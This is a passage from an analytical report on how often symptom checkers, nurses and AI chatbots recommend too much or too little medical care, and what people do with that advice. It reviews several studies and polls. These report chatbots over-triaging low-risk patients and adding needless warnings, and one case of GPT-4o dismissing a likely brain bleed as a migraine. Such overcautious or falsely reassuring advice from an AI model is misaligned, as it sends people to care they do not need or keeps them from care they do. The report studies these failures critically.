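Even on these posts, the programs recognized only 47% of the self-care cases. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) found a similar pattern across 19 studies. On average, symptom checkers gave the right advice for 75% of emergencies and 42% of self-care cases. People without medical training, deciding on their own, were right about 68% and 36%. Both the programs and their users are therefore weakest at recognizing when self-care is enough, which is the decision that matters most for unneeded care.

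Tests built from past triage failures don't measure well how often symptom checkers send people to the hospital unnecessarily. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reports that one program was 91% accurate on real cases that had originally been triaged wrongly. But triage errors reported to the authorities are presumably mostly missed emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the hospital would also do well on them.

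### Tests on real patients

Meer and colleagues tested the Swiss program on 2,543 adults who came to an emergency center in the town of Baden. Patients answered the program's questions on a tablet, and a physician then read the report and decided which levels of urgency were acceptable. The program over-triaged 17.7% of the patients and under-triaged 8.3%.

The study checked under-triage more thoroughly than over-triage. Two more physicians reviewed the 210 cases of apparent under-triage and agreed about only 50 of them. A panel of five then considered those 50. In four cases a majority thought the advice had probably endangered the patient, but the panel was never unanimous about this. The 450 cases of over-triage got no second opinion. Meer and colleagues expect that one would have reduced the number, and they are probably right. Meer founded and runs the company that makes the program,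 though an independent statistician analyzed the data.

*Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2021) describes a Canadian test of a decision tree with 247 questions and computational steps on 581 people in waiting rooms. The program chose the right place for care 73% of the time, and the patients themselves did so 58% of the time. It caught all ten emergencies, but ten cases are too few to show that it's safe. If the emergency-department patients had followed its advice, hospital visits would have fallen by 55%.

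That last figure is easy to misread because everyone in the sample had already gone to the hospital, so the program could only have reduced the number of visits. The sample did not include people who stayed home, some of whom the program might have sent to the hospital. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how it would perform for that group.

The most recent overview, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. The team screened more than 1,400 records and found only four studies that met its criteria, which included testing a triage program on real patients in primary care. All four, including the Canadian study, tested programs with fixed rules, and none tested a chatbot. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29% and under-triage from 2% to 17%.

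None of the four studies reported a serious adverse event that it attributed to the program, but none of them assessed adverse events. Alamoudi and colleagues also suggest that over-triage may lead to unneeded care, since 60% of over-triaged users in one Dutch study intended to follow the advice. *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018), the study in question, included only ten over-triaged users, so the 60% is about six people. A better figure from the same study is that 65% of 4,456 users intended to follow the advice they got.

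### Why the rates can't be compared

Two of the reviews above report very different results for the same study, a 2020 test of symptom checkers on 200 vignettes. Wallace and colleagues list its average triage accuracy as 90%, while the 2025 review lists it as 26%. The higher figure probably includes all advice that the testers judged safe, while the lower one includes only exact matches on a scale with six levels of urgency.

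Differences in urgency scales also make results hard to compare. The Dutch app's results have two levels, "call a doctor" or "don't", so a mistake about how soon to call doesn't count. The Swiss program has 17 levels, but its judges could accept several of them for the same patient. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, a German study of 378 emergency patients, found over-triage in 57% of cases. Much of that came from how it matched the app's levels to the hospital's, which counted patients due to see a family doctor within four hours as over-triaged. When Alamoudi and colleagues compared three of their studies on a single question, whether the user needed a professional at all, the results were more similar and the pooled over-triage rate was about 10%.

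Studies also usually calculate the over-triage rate as a share of everyone in the study, whereas the false-alarm rate is a share of only the people who didn't need the care. The Dutch app over-triaged 10 of 126 users, or 8%, but 87 of the 126 needed a doctor and so couldn't have been over-triaged. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 10 of the remaining 39, or 26%. The table gives both rates for the studies with enough detail to calculate them.

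| Study | Who used the program | Who judged the answer | Over-triage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 300 family-clinic patients | Physicians, after treatment | 7% | 8% (hospital) |
| Verzantvoort and colleagues | 126 users of a phone app | Nurse, by telephone | 8% | 26% (any doctor) |
| Chan and colleagues | 281 emergency-department patients | Physicians, after treatment | 27% | 40% (hospital) |
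| Önler and colleagues | 2,274 walk-in emergency patients | Emergency physician, at triage | 51% | 71% (urgent care) |

The two Canadian rows describe the same program. Its false-alarm rate was five times as high in emergency departments as in family clinics, probably because people who go to the hospital report more severe symptoms, even when nothing serious turns out to be wrong. A program's false-alarm rate therefore depends on who is answering its questions, and we can't infer from either setting what the rate would be among people at home deciding whether to seek care.

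The mix of cases, or *case mix*, can change a program's overall error rate even if its error rate for each kind of case stays the same. In the 2020 audit, a third of the vignettes were emergencies, which can't be over-triaged because there is nothing more urgent to recommend. The apps over-triaged 22% of all the vignettes. Suppose that among real users only 1% have an emergency, 29% need a doctor less urgently and 70% can look after themselves. With the same error rates for each kind of case, the apps would over-triage 42% of users.

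The judges also differed in what they knew. Chan and colleagues classified patients by their final diagnosis and treatment and ignored the symptoms they came in with. A patient whose tight chest proved to be indigestion could count as over-triaged, even if it took a hospital test to find that out. The Swiss physicians judged over-triage from symptoms alone, which is fairer to a program that has no other information. But they read those symptoms in a report the program had written, so they couldn't notice a question it had failed to ask.

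The person entering the symptoms can also affect the result. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) notes that vignettes rarely include all the information a program asks for. Clinicians fill the gaps using medical judgment, while other testers guess or skip the question. Partly for such reasons, the measured accuracy of one program, Symptomate, has ranged from 11.5% to 77.8% across studies.

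### Nurses on the telephone

In many health systems, nurses decide by telephone whether a caller needs to be seen, often with software that prompts them with questions. Like symptom checkers, they over-triage some callers. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls to Danish out-of-hours services. Nurses using such software over-triaged 9.1% of callers to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 4.3% for family doctors, but under-triaged only 3.7%, compared with 7.3% for family doctors. The nurses seem to have had a lower threshold for sending people in, as the 2015 apps did compared with those of 2020.

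Other studies give higher rates for telephone triage, partly because the Danish physicians counted only the more serious errors. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, put over-triage in primary care, mostly by telephone, at 13% to 19% and under-triage at 10% to 19%. Some of the team worked for companies that make digital triage tools. These ranges overlap with the 8% to 29% for symptom checkers, so there's no good evidence that the programs as a group are much worse or much better than nurses.

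The mix of cases also distorts the results of telephone studies. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, an older Dutch study, actors called out-of-hours centers with problems of low or moderate urgency. The staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls and overestimated it in 1%. Another Dutch study, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found over-triage in 19% of patients.

A fair comparison would have a nurse and a program assess the same patients and a third party judge which was right. The Dutch app study gave both the same patients, as did a Finnish study of 877 patients, included in Alamoudi and colleagues' review, that found 29% over-triage. But both studies treated the nurse's answer as correct, so every disagreement counted as the program's mistake.

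## How often chatbots recommend too much or too little care

The best-known test of a health chatbot, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), found frequent errors in both directions. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor in 64.8% of its answers about patients who could safely stay home, and it failed to recommend the emergency department in 51.6% of its answers about emergencies. The first figure is based on only four cases and the second on only two. Later studies with more cases and more models mostly find that chatbots recommend too much care more often than too little, though error rates vary enormously with the cases and with how the researchers phrase the question.

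### How the ChatGPT Health test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added data such as vital signs, examination findings and lab results. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes had a correct answer on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Half of the scenarios were borderline, and for these either of two neighboring levels counted as correct. Three physicians independently chose the correct levels using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the team's hospital.

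The team entered each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender and sometimes adding an obstacle to getting care or a remark from someone who played the symptoms down. They collected all 960 answers from January 9 to 11, within days of ChatGPT Health's launch. According to the study's log, it was running on GPT-5 mini, a small model. The table covers the scenarios with a single correct level.

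| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| Doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends, so making it more cautious overall would help with emergencies but worsen its answers in the least urgent cases. The patient's race, gender and access to care made no statistically significant difference. In borderline cases, 13% of answers shifted to another level with the remark that played down the symptoms, compared with 3% without it.

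### Four patients who could stay home

The 64.8% explained earlier doesn't measure needless trips to the emergency department. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent nobody there who didn't have an emergency, and that the excess advice was to do things like schedule a doctor's appointment. That may be true of the patients who could stay home, but of the 160 answers about patients who needed a doctor within two days, 35 recommended the emergency department, the only higher level. Of those 35, 22 concerned a single scenario about Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness on one side of the face that usually clears up but can look like a stroke.

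The home-care figure is based on four scenarios. The study's supplement breaks down the errors by specialty and type of data, which is enough to calculate the error rate for each scenario.

| Scenario | Doctor recommended, symptoms only | Doctor recommended, with data |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat with mild fever | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Harmless palpitations | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Blood in urine after exercise | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
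| Rectal bleeding in a young adult | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The sore throat is the clearest case of too much care. A viral sore throat normally clears up in about a week, so an appointment in a few weeks is pointless. An earlier appointment may lead to an antibiotic, which does nothing for a virus.

The palpitations case is harder to judge. The diagnosis was harmless extra heartbeats, but a doctor would normally want a tracing of the heart's rhythm before making it. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the symptom-only versions by removing the data and keeping the same correct answer. A patient who knows only that their heart sometimes flutters doesn't have the information that shows staying home is safe, so advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks seems reasonable.

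Much the same is true of blood in the urine after exercise, which doctors usually confirm is harmless by repeating the test after rest. In another scenario in the same study, a patient with painless blood in the urine needed to see a doctor within days or weeks because it could mean cancer.

The rectal bleeding scenario barely belongs on the list. The study's inventory gives its diagnosis as "Hemorrhoids vs colorectal concern", and many doctors would want to examine the patient within a few weeks. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor in 31 of 32 answers, which is hard to call a mistake. Without this scenario, the over-triage rate would be 54% overall and 15% when the patient had data.

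The supplement doesn't separate the answers that recommended a visit within 24–48 hours from those that recommended one in the next few weeks. Recommending the earlier visit would be much harder to defend, at least for the rectal bleeding. The wording of the messages may also have led the chatbots to recommend more care. Even the symptom-only messages opened with a question about what "these results" might mean, though they contained no results, and that could suggest that a test had found something.

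So the 95.3% rate for patients with symptoms alone mixes real over-triage with advice that many doctors would give, and the 34.4% rate for patients with data comes mostly from one debatable scenario. This matters at population scale because, with the same invented inputs as before, a false-alarm rate of 65% would add about 237,000 unneeded visits per million conversations, while a rate of 15% would add about 9,000.

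### Two emergencies and the format of the question

The 51.6% figure comes from 64 answers, 33 of which recommended too little care. Of those 33, 28 concerned a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other five concerned early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. In several answers about the asthma attack, ChatGPT Health wrote that the patient needed prompt treatment but still chose "within 24–48 hours".

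The team also tested four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six scenarios, it missed the emergency in 17% of answers. Neither 17% nor 51.6% is a good estimate for real users, because nobody knows how many real emergencies look like a textbook stroke and how many like a slowly worsening asthma attack. In the invented population, the advice brings a net total of about 40 people with emergencies to care per million conversations if the miss rate is 51.6%, and about 1,350 if it is 17%.

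An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study's design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions and add context, whereas the study had it answer after a single message. The messages did tell the chatbot to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

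*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the 60 vignettes, without the variants. Half of the formats kept the original wording, and half used a rewrite with the same facts in a patient's voice. With each wording, the model either had to pick a letter or could answer freely. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then sorted the free answers, including their own, into the four levels.

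| Wording and type of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original, free | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's style, letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's style, free | 79% | 50% |

When the messages used the patient's wording and the models could answer freely, they missed half of the emergencies, about as many as ChatGPT Health did. But in every one of those cases, the models advised the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges put these answers under "within 24–48 hours". When the same models had to respond to the same messages by picking a lettered option, they usually chose the emergency department.

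OpenAI was therefore right that the format matters a great deal. The results don't support the further idea that chatbots do better in natural conversation, because accuracy was lowest with natural wording and free answers. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural interaction restores triage accuracy, based on 17 scenarios the team wrote with AI's help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that claim doesn't hold in general. They also tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health itself, and nobody answered the models' questions.

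With the patient's wording and free answers, about 12% of the judges' ratings indicated too much care and 10% too little. The paper concentrates on emergencies and gives no separate figure for patients who could stay home. It considerably weakens the 51.6% figure but neither confirms nor refutes the 64.8% figure, which matters more for unneeded care.

A physician's review of a small sample of answers, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues had chosen to be difficult, also casts doubt on the answer key. For 15 disputed answers, the physician chose the same level of care as the key only six times. The physician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. If doctors disagree that often about the correct level, no chatbot could score close to 100%, and some of what these studies count as over-triage is a reasonable difference of opinion.

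### How models compare with doctors

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors on the same cases. It used almost 2,000 cases from exam questions, messages to cancer doctors, written clinical scenarios and a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to come in for a visit, and whether to order something like a test or a referral. A panel of ten physicians answered the same questions for about a third of the cases, and the majority vote of three physicians counted as the correct answer.

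The paper compares two error rates, "harm" (mostly failures to recommend needed care) and "overburden" (unnecessary escalation). It shows both only as points on a graph, but the appendix lists each rater's accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on patients who needed a visit and on those who didn't. Those two numbers allow a rough estimate of the error rates, assuming that about 85% of the patients needed a visit, which fits the paper's description of the data.

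| Who answered | Accuracy on visits | Unneeded visits recommended (false-alarm rate) | Needed visits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 6% | 3% |
| Physicians | 94% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 62% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 83% | 22% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70% | 35% | 29% |

Llama's accuracy was within five percentage points of the physicians', but it recommended a visit to about six times as large a share of the patients who didn't need one. This had little effect on overall accuracy because most of the patients did need a visit.

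Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do. That holds for most of the five models, but GPT-4o, once the standard model in ChatGPT, seems to be an exception for visits. By the same method, GPT-4o appears to have recognized 76% of the patients who could manage at home, compared with 81% for the physicians. The comparison also favors the physicians, because each had a vote on what counted as correct.

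The study's more worrying finding is that the models became less accurate when patients sounded more emotional. The team had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages to sound slightly more emotional, by adding words such as "really" and "very", or slightly less certain, with words such as "maybe". In cases where the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same, the emotional wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on visits from 95% to 87% and Qwen's from 93% to 78%. The physicians' accuracy rose by about one point.

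These errors also go in both directions. One patient had a stomachache after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for a test or referral. All five models gave the same advice at first, but all five recommended one or the other when the patient sounded less certain. Another patient, who was being treated for cancer, had found it painful to swallow for a week. The physicians wanted a visit and further tests or a referral, but four of the five models recommended neither after a rewrite that changed only a few words.

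Gourabathina and colleagues report that unnecessary escalation often increased after the rewrites. If emotional wording has this effect on current chatbots, people worried enough to make a needless visit would be the least likely to get reassurance, and chatbots would prevent fewer such visits.

All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and four were small enough to run on the researchers' own machines, so the error rates are very weak evidence of the advice someone would get from ChatGPT or Gemini today. The finding about tone may be more likely to apply to newer models, but checking that would require repeating the test.

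### Advice that comes before the question

A randomized trial at Oxford with members of the public showed that real patients often leave out the detail that matters most, so the best reply is often a question. *CARE-Bench* measures whether models ask for the missing information. Its 500 cases reveal the patient's story in one to three steps, and the right action at each step is to ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a nonurgent visit or recommend urgent care. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 269 of these steps twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

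When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 19.0% of answers without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended a nonurgent visit instead. In the paper's example, a user wrote only that they felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. ChatGPT told them to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, went through the common causes and only then asked whether the room was spinning.

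The instruction led the models to miss fewer patients who needed care but recommend unnecessary care more often. The table shows both error rates for four of the models and the average for all eleven.

| Model | Unneeded care, no instruction | Unneeded care, instruction | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 41% | 49% | 31% | 14% |
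| GPT-5.5 | 43% | 57% | 23% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34% | 48% | 29% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% | 35% | 6% | 18% |
| Gemini Pro | 7% | 15% | 79% | 64% |

"Unneeded care" is a broad term here, because for 74 of the 123 steps that could produce this error, the right action was to ask a question, and some of those patients turned out to need a doctor. The steps where self-care was right are a better guide to overuse. The models got 55% of them right without the instruction and 45% with it. This is not much better than symptom checkers, which recognized an average of 42% of self-care cases across 19 studies, though the cases were different.

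Results also varied widely between models, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro at almost opposite extremes. A statement about how often "chatbots" over-triage therefore means little unless it names the model. Some of Gemini Pro's odd result may come from a limit on answer length, which could have cut off recommendations near the end. *CARE-Bench* flags 14% of the answers given without the instruction as possibly affected.

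The benchmark has other weaknesses. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and sorted the models' answers, including its own, into the four actions. A doctoral candidate in public health checked the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that required clinical judgment. In an audit of 120 answers, one human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's sorting 95% of the time and another agreed 85% of the time. That agreement is decent, but there could still be errors in borderline cases between self-care and a visit.

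### Why chatbots recommend too much care

Missing information is the cause with the best evidence. In the ChatGPT Health study, the two versions of each scenario described the same patient, and adding data cut over-triage among patients who could stay home from 95% to 34%. *CARE-Bench* also supports this explanation. With the instruction, models were right 74% of the time once they had all the patient's information, but only 58% across all steps.

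Missing information makes models recommend too little care more often, as well as too much. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the patient's wording and let models answer freely, removing the data raised the share of ratings that indicated too much care only from 11% to 13%, but raised the share that indicated too little from 5% to 14%. Whether a model mostly over-triages or under-triages depends on which patients use it, and among people asking about minor symptoms at home, the extra mistakes will mostly be false alarms.

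People in AI would probably first attribute chatbots' excess caution to safety training. Developers train their models to avoid harmful advice, and a missed heart attack looks far worse to a grader than an unneeded appointment. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, blame this kind of training for excess caution, and Gourabathina and colleagues suggest something similar. The explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it. A proper test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

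The closest thing to evidence for the theory is the instruction in *CARE-Bench*, which raised the rate of unneeded care in nine of the eleven models. This shows that a few words of instruction can move the threshold for recommending care, but the instruction asked for brevity as well as safety and action, so the word "safe" may not have caused the increase. Yamin and colleagues found that leading models differ much more in their thresholds than in their ability to rank patients by urgency. This also fits the theory, because it suggests that caution depends partly on how each company builds its model.

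A third possible cause is that chatbots can't follow up. A doctor who sends a patient home can phone the next morning, but a chatbot usually gets no further information unless the user comes back. That would justify sending more people in for care. Models partly make up for this. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free-form answers gave conditional advice, such as going in if the pain returned within a few hours, and 37% asked at least one question. Removing the ban on questions, along with the rest of the answer format, barely changed accuracy. But nobody replied to the questions, so the test provides little evidence of how a real exchange would affect accuracy.

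Guo and colleagues also attribute excess caution to companies' fear of liability, again without direct evidence. The errors fit this explanation poorly. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would want its chatbot to send everyone with a severe asthma attack to the emergency department, but ChatGPT Health failed to do that in 28 of 32 answers. Fear of lawsuits could still explain why chatbots so often default to "see a doctor", because that advice protects the company in most other cases.

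Longer reasoning might lead models to send in more patients needlessly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to separate how serious a condition could be from how soon the patient needs to be seen. With this instruction, two Claude models sent in more patients needlessly when they reasoned at length than when they answered directly, mostly in the symptom-only cases. The difference came from a single run, and the paper presents the effect only as a hypothesis. But it makes sense that a model that reasons longer about a headache would think of more frightening causes.

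### When caution harms anxious users

Most objections to over-triage are about wasted appointments. Guo and colleagues argue that overly cautious answers can also make people ill, especially those with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who is repeatedly told to watch for symptoms may check their body compulsively, wash until their skin is raw or get tests that carry their own risks. Others become so afraid of contamination that they avoid clinics and miss care they need.

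Guo and colleagues tested three chatbots with 21 questions based on the past, present or hypothetical worries of two team members who have or had OCD. By their count, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, GPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. One question was about a dog that had walked past very close to the user, who wasn't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini advised washing any exposed skin and immediately contacting medical authorities about rabies. The other two told the user the risk was very low.

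This evidence is weak. A team member who helped write the questions also judged nearly all of the answers, and the study didn't measure whether the answers made anyone more anxious. It didn't test for answers that were too reassuring, so a chatbot that told everyone not to worry would have scored very well. The models are also more than a year old.

Guo and colleagues respond to the objection that a cautious chatbot does less harm overall because a missed emergency is much worse than an anxious evening. They reply that anxious people are not a small minority, citing research that puts them at 30% to 50% of those who look up health questions online. They also argue that chatbots can be less cautious with these users without making anyone else less safe. This is surely right in the case of the dog that walked past, since nobody benefits from treating a nonexistent exposure as an emergency.

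It's less convincing for chest pain. Guo and colleagues themselves compare a cautious chatbot to a diagnostic test that can't separate the sick from the healthy very well and therefore must produce many false alarms. Unless such a test gets better at separating them, reducing false alarms means missing more disease. Anxious people have heart attacks too, so a chatbot that discounts symptoms because the writer sounds worried will eventually discount those of a real heart attack.

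Reassurance can also be a problem for people with OCD. Therapists try to wean them off seeking it, because the relief wears off and they ask again. One test question came from someone with chest pain that doctors had already found harmless more than 20 times. ChatGPT advised against going to the emergency room, suggested ways to manage anxiety and recommended longer-term care from a cardiologist and a therapist. That was probably better than sending the person to the emergency room or simply telling them they were fine, but on a four-level triage scale it would count only as advice to see a doctor.

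## What users do with the advice and whether demand for care rises

Error rates like these describe what chatbots recommend, but whether clinics get busier depends on what people do with the advice, and there is much less evidence on that. People who consult a chatbot often end up with a worse plan than the chatbot would have given a researcher, and they seem much more willing to accept advice to stay home than advice to seek care. There seems to be no good measurement of whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of visits.

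### How people used the chatbots in the Oxford trial

The Oxford trial mentioned earlier (Bean et al., *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well people can use a chatbot's advice. The researchers gave 1,298 volunteers written scenarios about ten medical conditions and asked them what the problem was and what they would do about it. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to use GPT-4o, Command R+, Llama 3 or any other method, which usually meant Google or another search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

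Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models on their own identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action a little over 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People using search engines did better than chatbot users at identifying the condition, succeeding more than 40% of the time.

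Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, attributes most of the gap to the conversation. Volunteers gave information bit by bit, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two volunteers describing a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help at once. When the other called it a "terrible headache", GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient.

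That mistake would have kept someone home, but one example can't show which way most of the errors went. If 44% of people choose the right action, the other 56% could be going to emergency rooms unnecessarily, which would raise demand for care, or staying home with strokes, which would lower it. Science News doesn't report how many people made each kind of error.

The volunteers also weren't ill. They were given a tidy written scenario, whereas a real patient has to decide which of several sensations is worth mentioning. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Bean says real use is far messier than the controlled situations in which chatbots do well.

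The models date from 2024, and Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* notes that models have improved since. It's unclear how much that helps. The 2024 models already identified the condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge would hardly have closed the gap. Asking better questions might, but even the newer models in *CARE-Bench* usually failed to ask for missing information.

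### Whether people follow the advice

Some of the most detailed figures on this come from Symptomate, a free public symptom checker. For 28 weeks in 2025, its visitors could choose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, both of which passed their answers to the same diagnostic software. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared what the two groups said they would do next. The team works for Infermedica, which makes both versions.

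| Advice | Chatbot users who got it | Chatbot users who meant to follow it | Questionnaire users who meant to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 625 | 85% | 62% |
| See a doctor | 1,941 | 28% | 32% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 1,476 | 31% | 33% |
| Go to the emergency room | 723 | 24% | 11% |
| Call an ambulance | 339 | 12% | 5% |

Most chatbot users who were advised to stay home accepted the advice, but of the 4,479 told to seek some kind of care, only 27% planned to do what the chatbot recommended. If people generally behave like this, false alarms cause far fewer visits than one would expect from their number. In the earlier formula for unneeded visits, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 13% to 24% if 24% of people, rather than half, followed advice to seek care.

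The same reluctance is dangerous for people who really are having an emergency. Three in four of those told to go to the emergency room didn't plan to, and the software was presumably right about some of them.

Neither number translates directly into a forecast of demand. Someone who rejects advice to go to the emergency room may still call their own doctor in the morning, and many of the 85% who accepted self-care had probably never planned to see anyone. Demand depends on how many worried people change their minds, and the survey can't separate them from the rest. It also recorded only intentions, and just 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered it.

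Other figures on adherence are higher. In the Dutch app study described earlier, 65% of users intended to follow the advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed people who look up health information online and found that 30 of the 63 chatbot users had followed what they read, a lower rate than among users of search engines or health websites.

There is also some evidence that automated triage can steer people away from the emergency room. Marecka and colleagues cite a large Australian health system where it redirected more than half of the users who had planned to go there, and a Portuguese insurer where it redirected 48%. But these percentages, like the Canadian waiting-room figure, leave out anyone who had planned to stay home.

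### What people say they did

Several organizations have asked people whether AI changed their minds about seeing a doctor. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of recent users in the West Health–Gallup poll said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the previous 30 days, and projects this to about 14 million American adults. That's hard to reconcile with West Health's own estimate of 66 million users, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million, and some of those users hadn't asked AI anything that month.

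In a KFF survey, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health had not followed up with a doctor, and 58% of those who had asked about their mental health had not seen a mental health professional. People under 30 were about twice as likely as older adults to have used AI for a physical problem and then not seen a doctor. But people don't need to see a doctor about many questions, such as how much protein is in lentils.

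Only a few polls cover both directions. One is eHealth's *Half of Americans Say They Turn to AI for Medical Advice* (2026), a survey by an online insurance broker. The full breakdown appears in EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026): 37% of users said the advice had led them not to get care, 30% said it had led them to get care, 27% said it had changed nothing, and 6% had changed something about care they were already getting. (eHealth's own release gives 36% for the first group.)

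British surveys are no clearer. Workplace Insight's *People are using AI tools to self-diagnose* describes a poll for the insurer AXA Health in which 59% had delayed essential care and 59% had sought unnecessary appointments. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 18% of that group did both. Pharmacy Business reports another British survey in which about a fifth of those who chose AI decided against a consultation after getting its advice.

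| Poll | Who answered | Less care | More care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | Americans who used AI for health in the past 30 days | 14% skipped a visit | – |
| KFF | Americans who asked AI about physical health in the past year | 42% did not see a doctor afterwards | 58% did |
| eHealth | Insured Americans who use AI for medical advice | 37% | 30% |
| Workplace Insight | British adults | 59% delayed essential care | 59% sought unnecessary appointments |
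| Pharmacy Business | British adults who chose AI | About 20% decided against a consultation | – |

The eHealth row does not show that AI reduces demand for care, and it would not do so even with a larger sample. eHealth polled only about 1,000 people, of whom roughly 490 used AI for medical advice, so the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points.

The bigger problem is that people can't know what they would have done without the advice. Someone with a sore back who stays home after a chatbot says it will probably pass may sincerely report that the advice kept them from getting care, even if they would have stayed home anyway. If a fifth of the 37% would have stayed home anyway, and the 30% are all real extra visits, the net effect is more visits rather than fewer. But some of the 30% would have gone without the advice too.

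People also can't easily judge whether they needed the care. EMARKETER interprets eHealth's figures as a sign that chatbots may be falsely reassuring people. The figures could equally mean that chatbots spare people pointless appointments, and 19% of recent users in the West Health–Gallup poll did say that AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. PBS interviewed an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. If the ailment is a cold, everyone gains when she stays at work, but she would answer the eHealth question the same way if it were an early cancer.

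PBS concludes from polls that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, since about 8 in 10 adults still consult a professional. That figure rules out a collapse in demand, but it would hardly reflect a 5% change in either direction.

### What the records of visits show

Records of visits would be much better evidence, but a brief search found no study that uses insurance claims, appointment records or emergency-department data to isolate the effect of chatbots on demand for care. Such a study is hard to do because chatbots became available almost everywhere at once, leaving few unaffected places for comparison, and because medical records rarely show whether the patient asked a chatbot first.

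*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a month-long field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. When patients booked outpatient appointments online, the experiment randomly assigned whether they received a link to a medical chatbot. It covered 12,498 appointments, and patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had the link.

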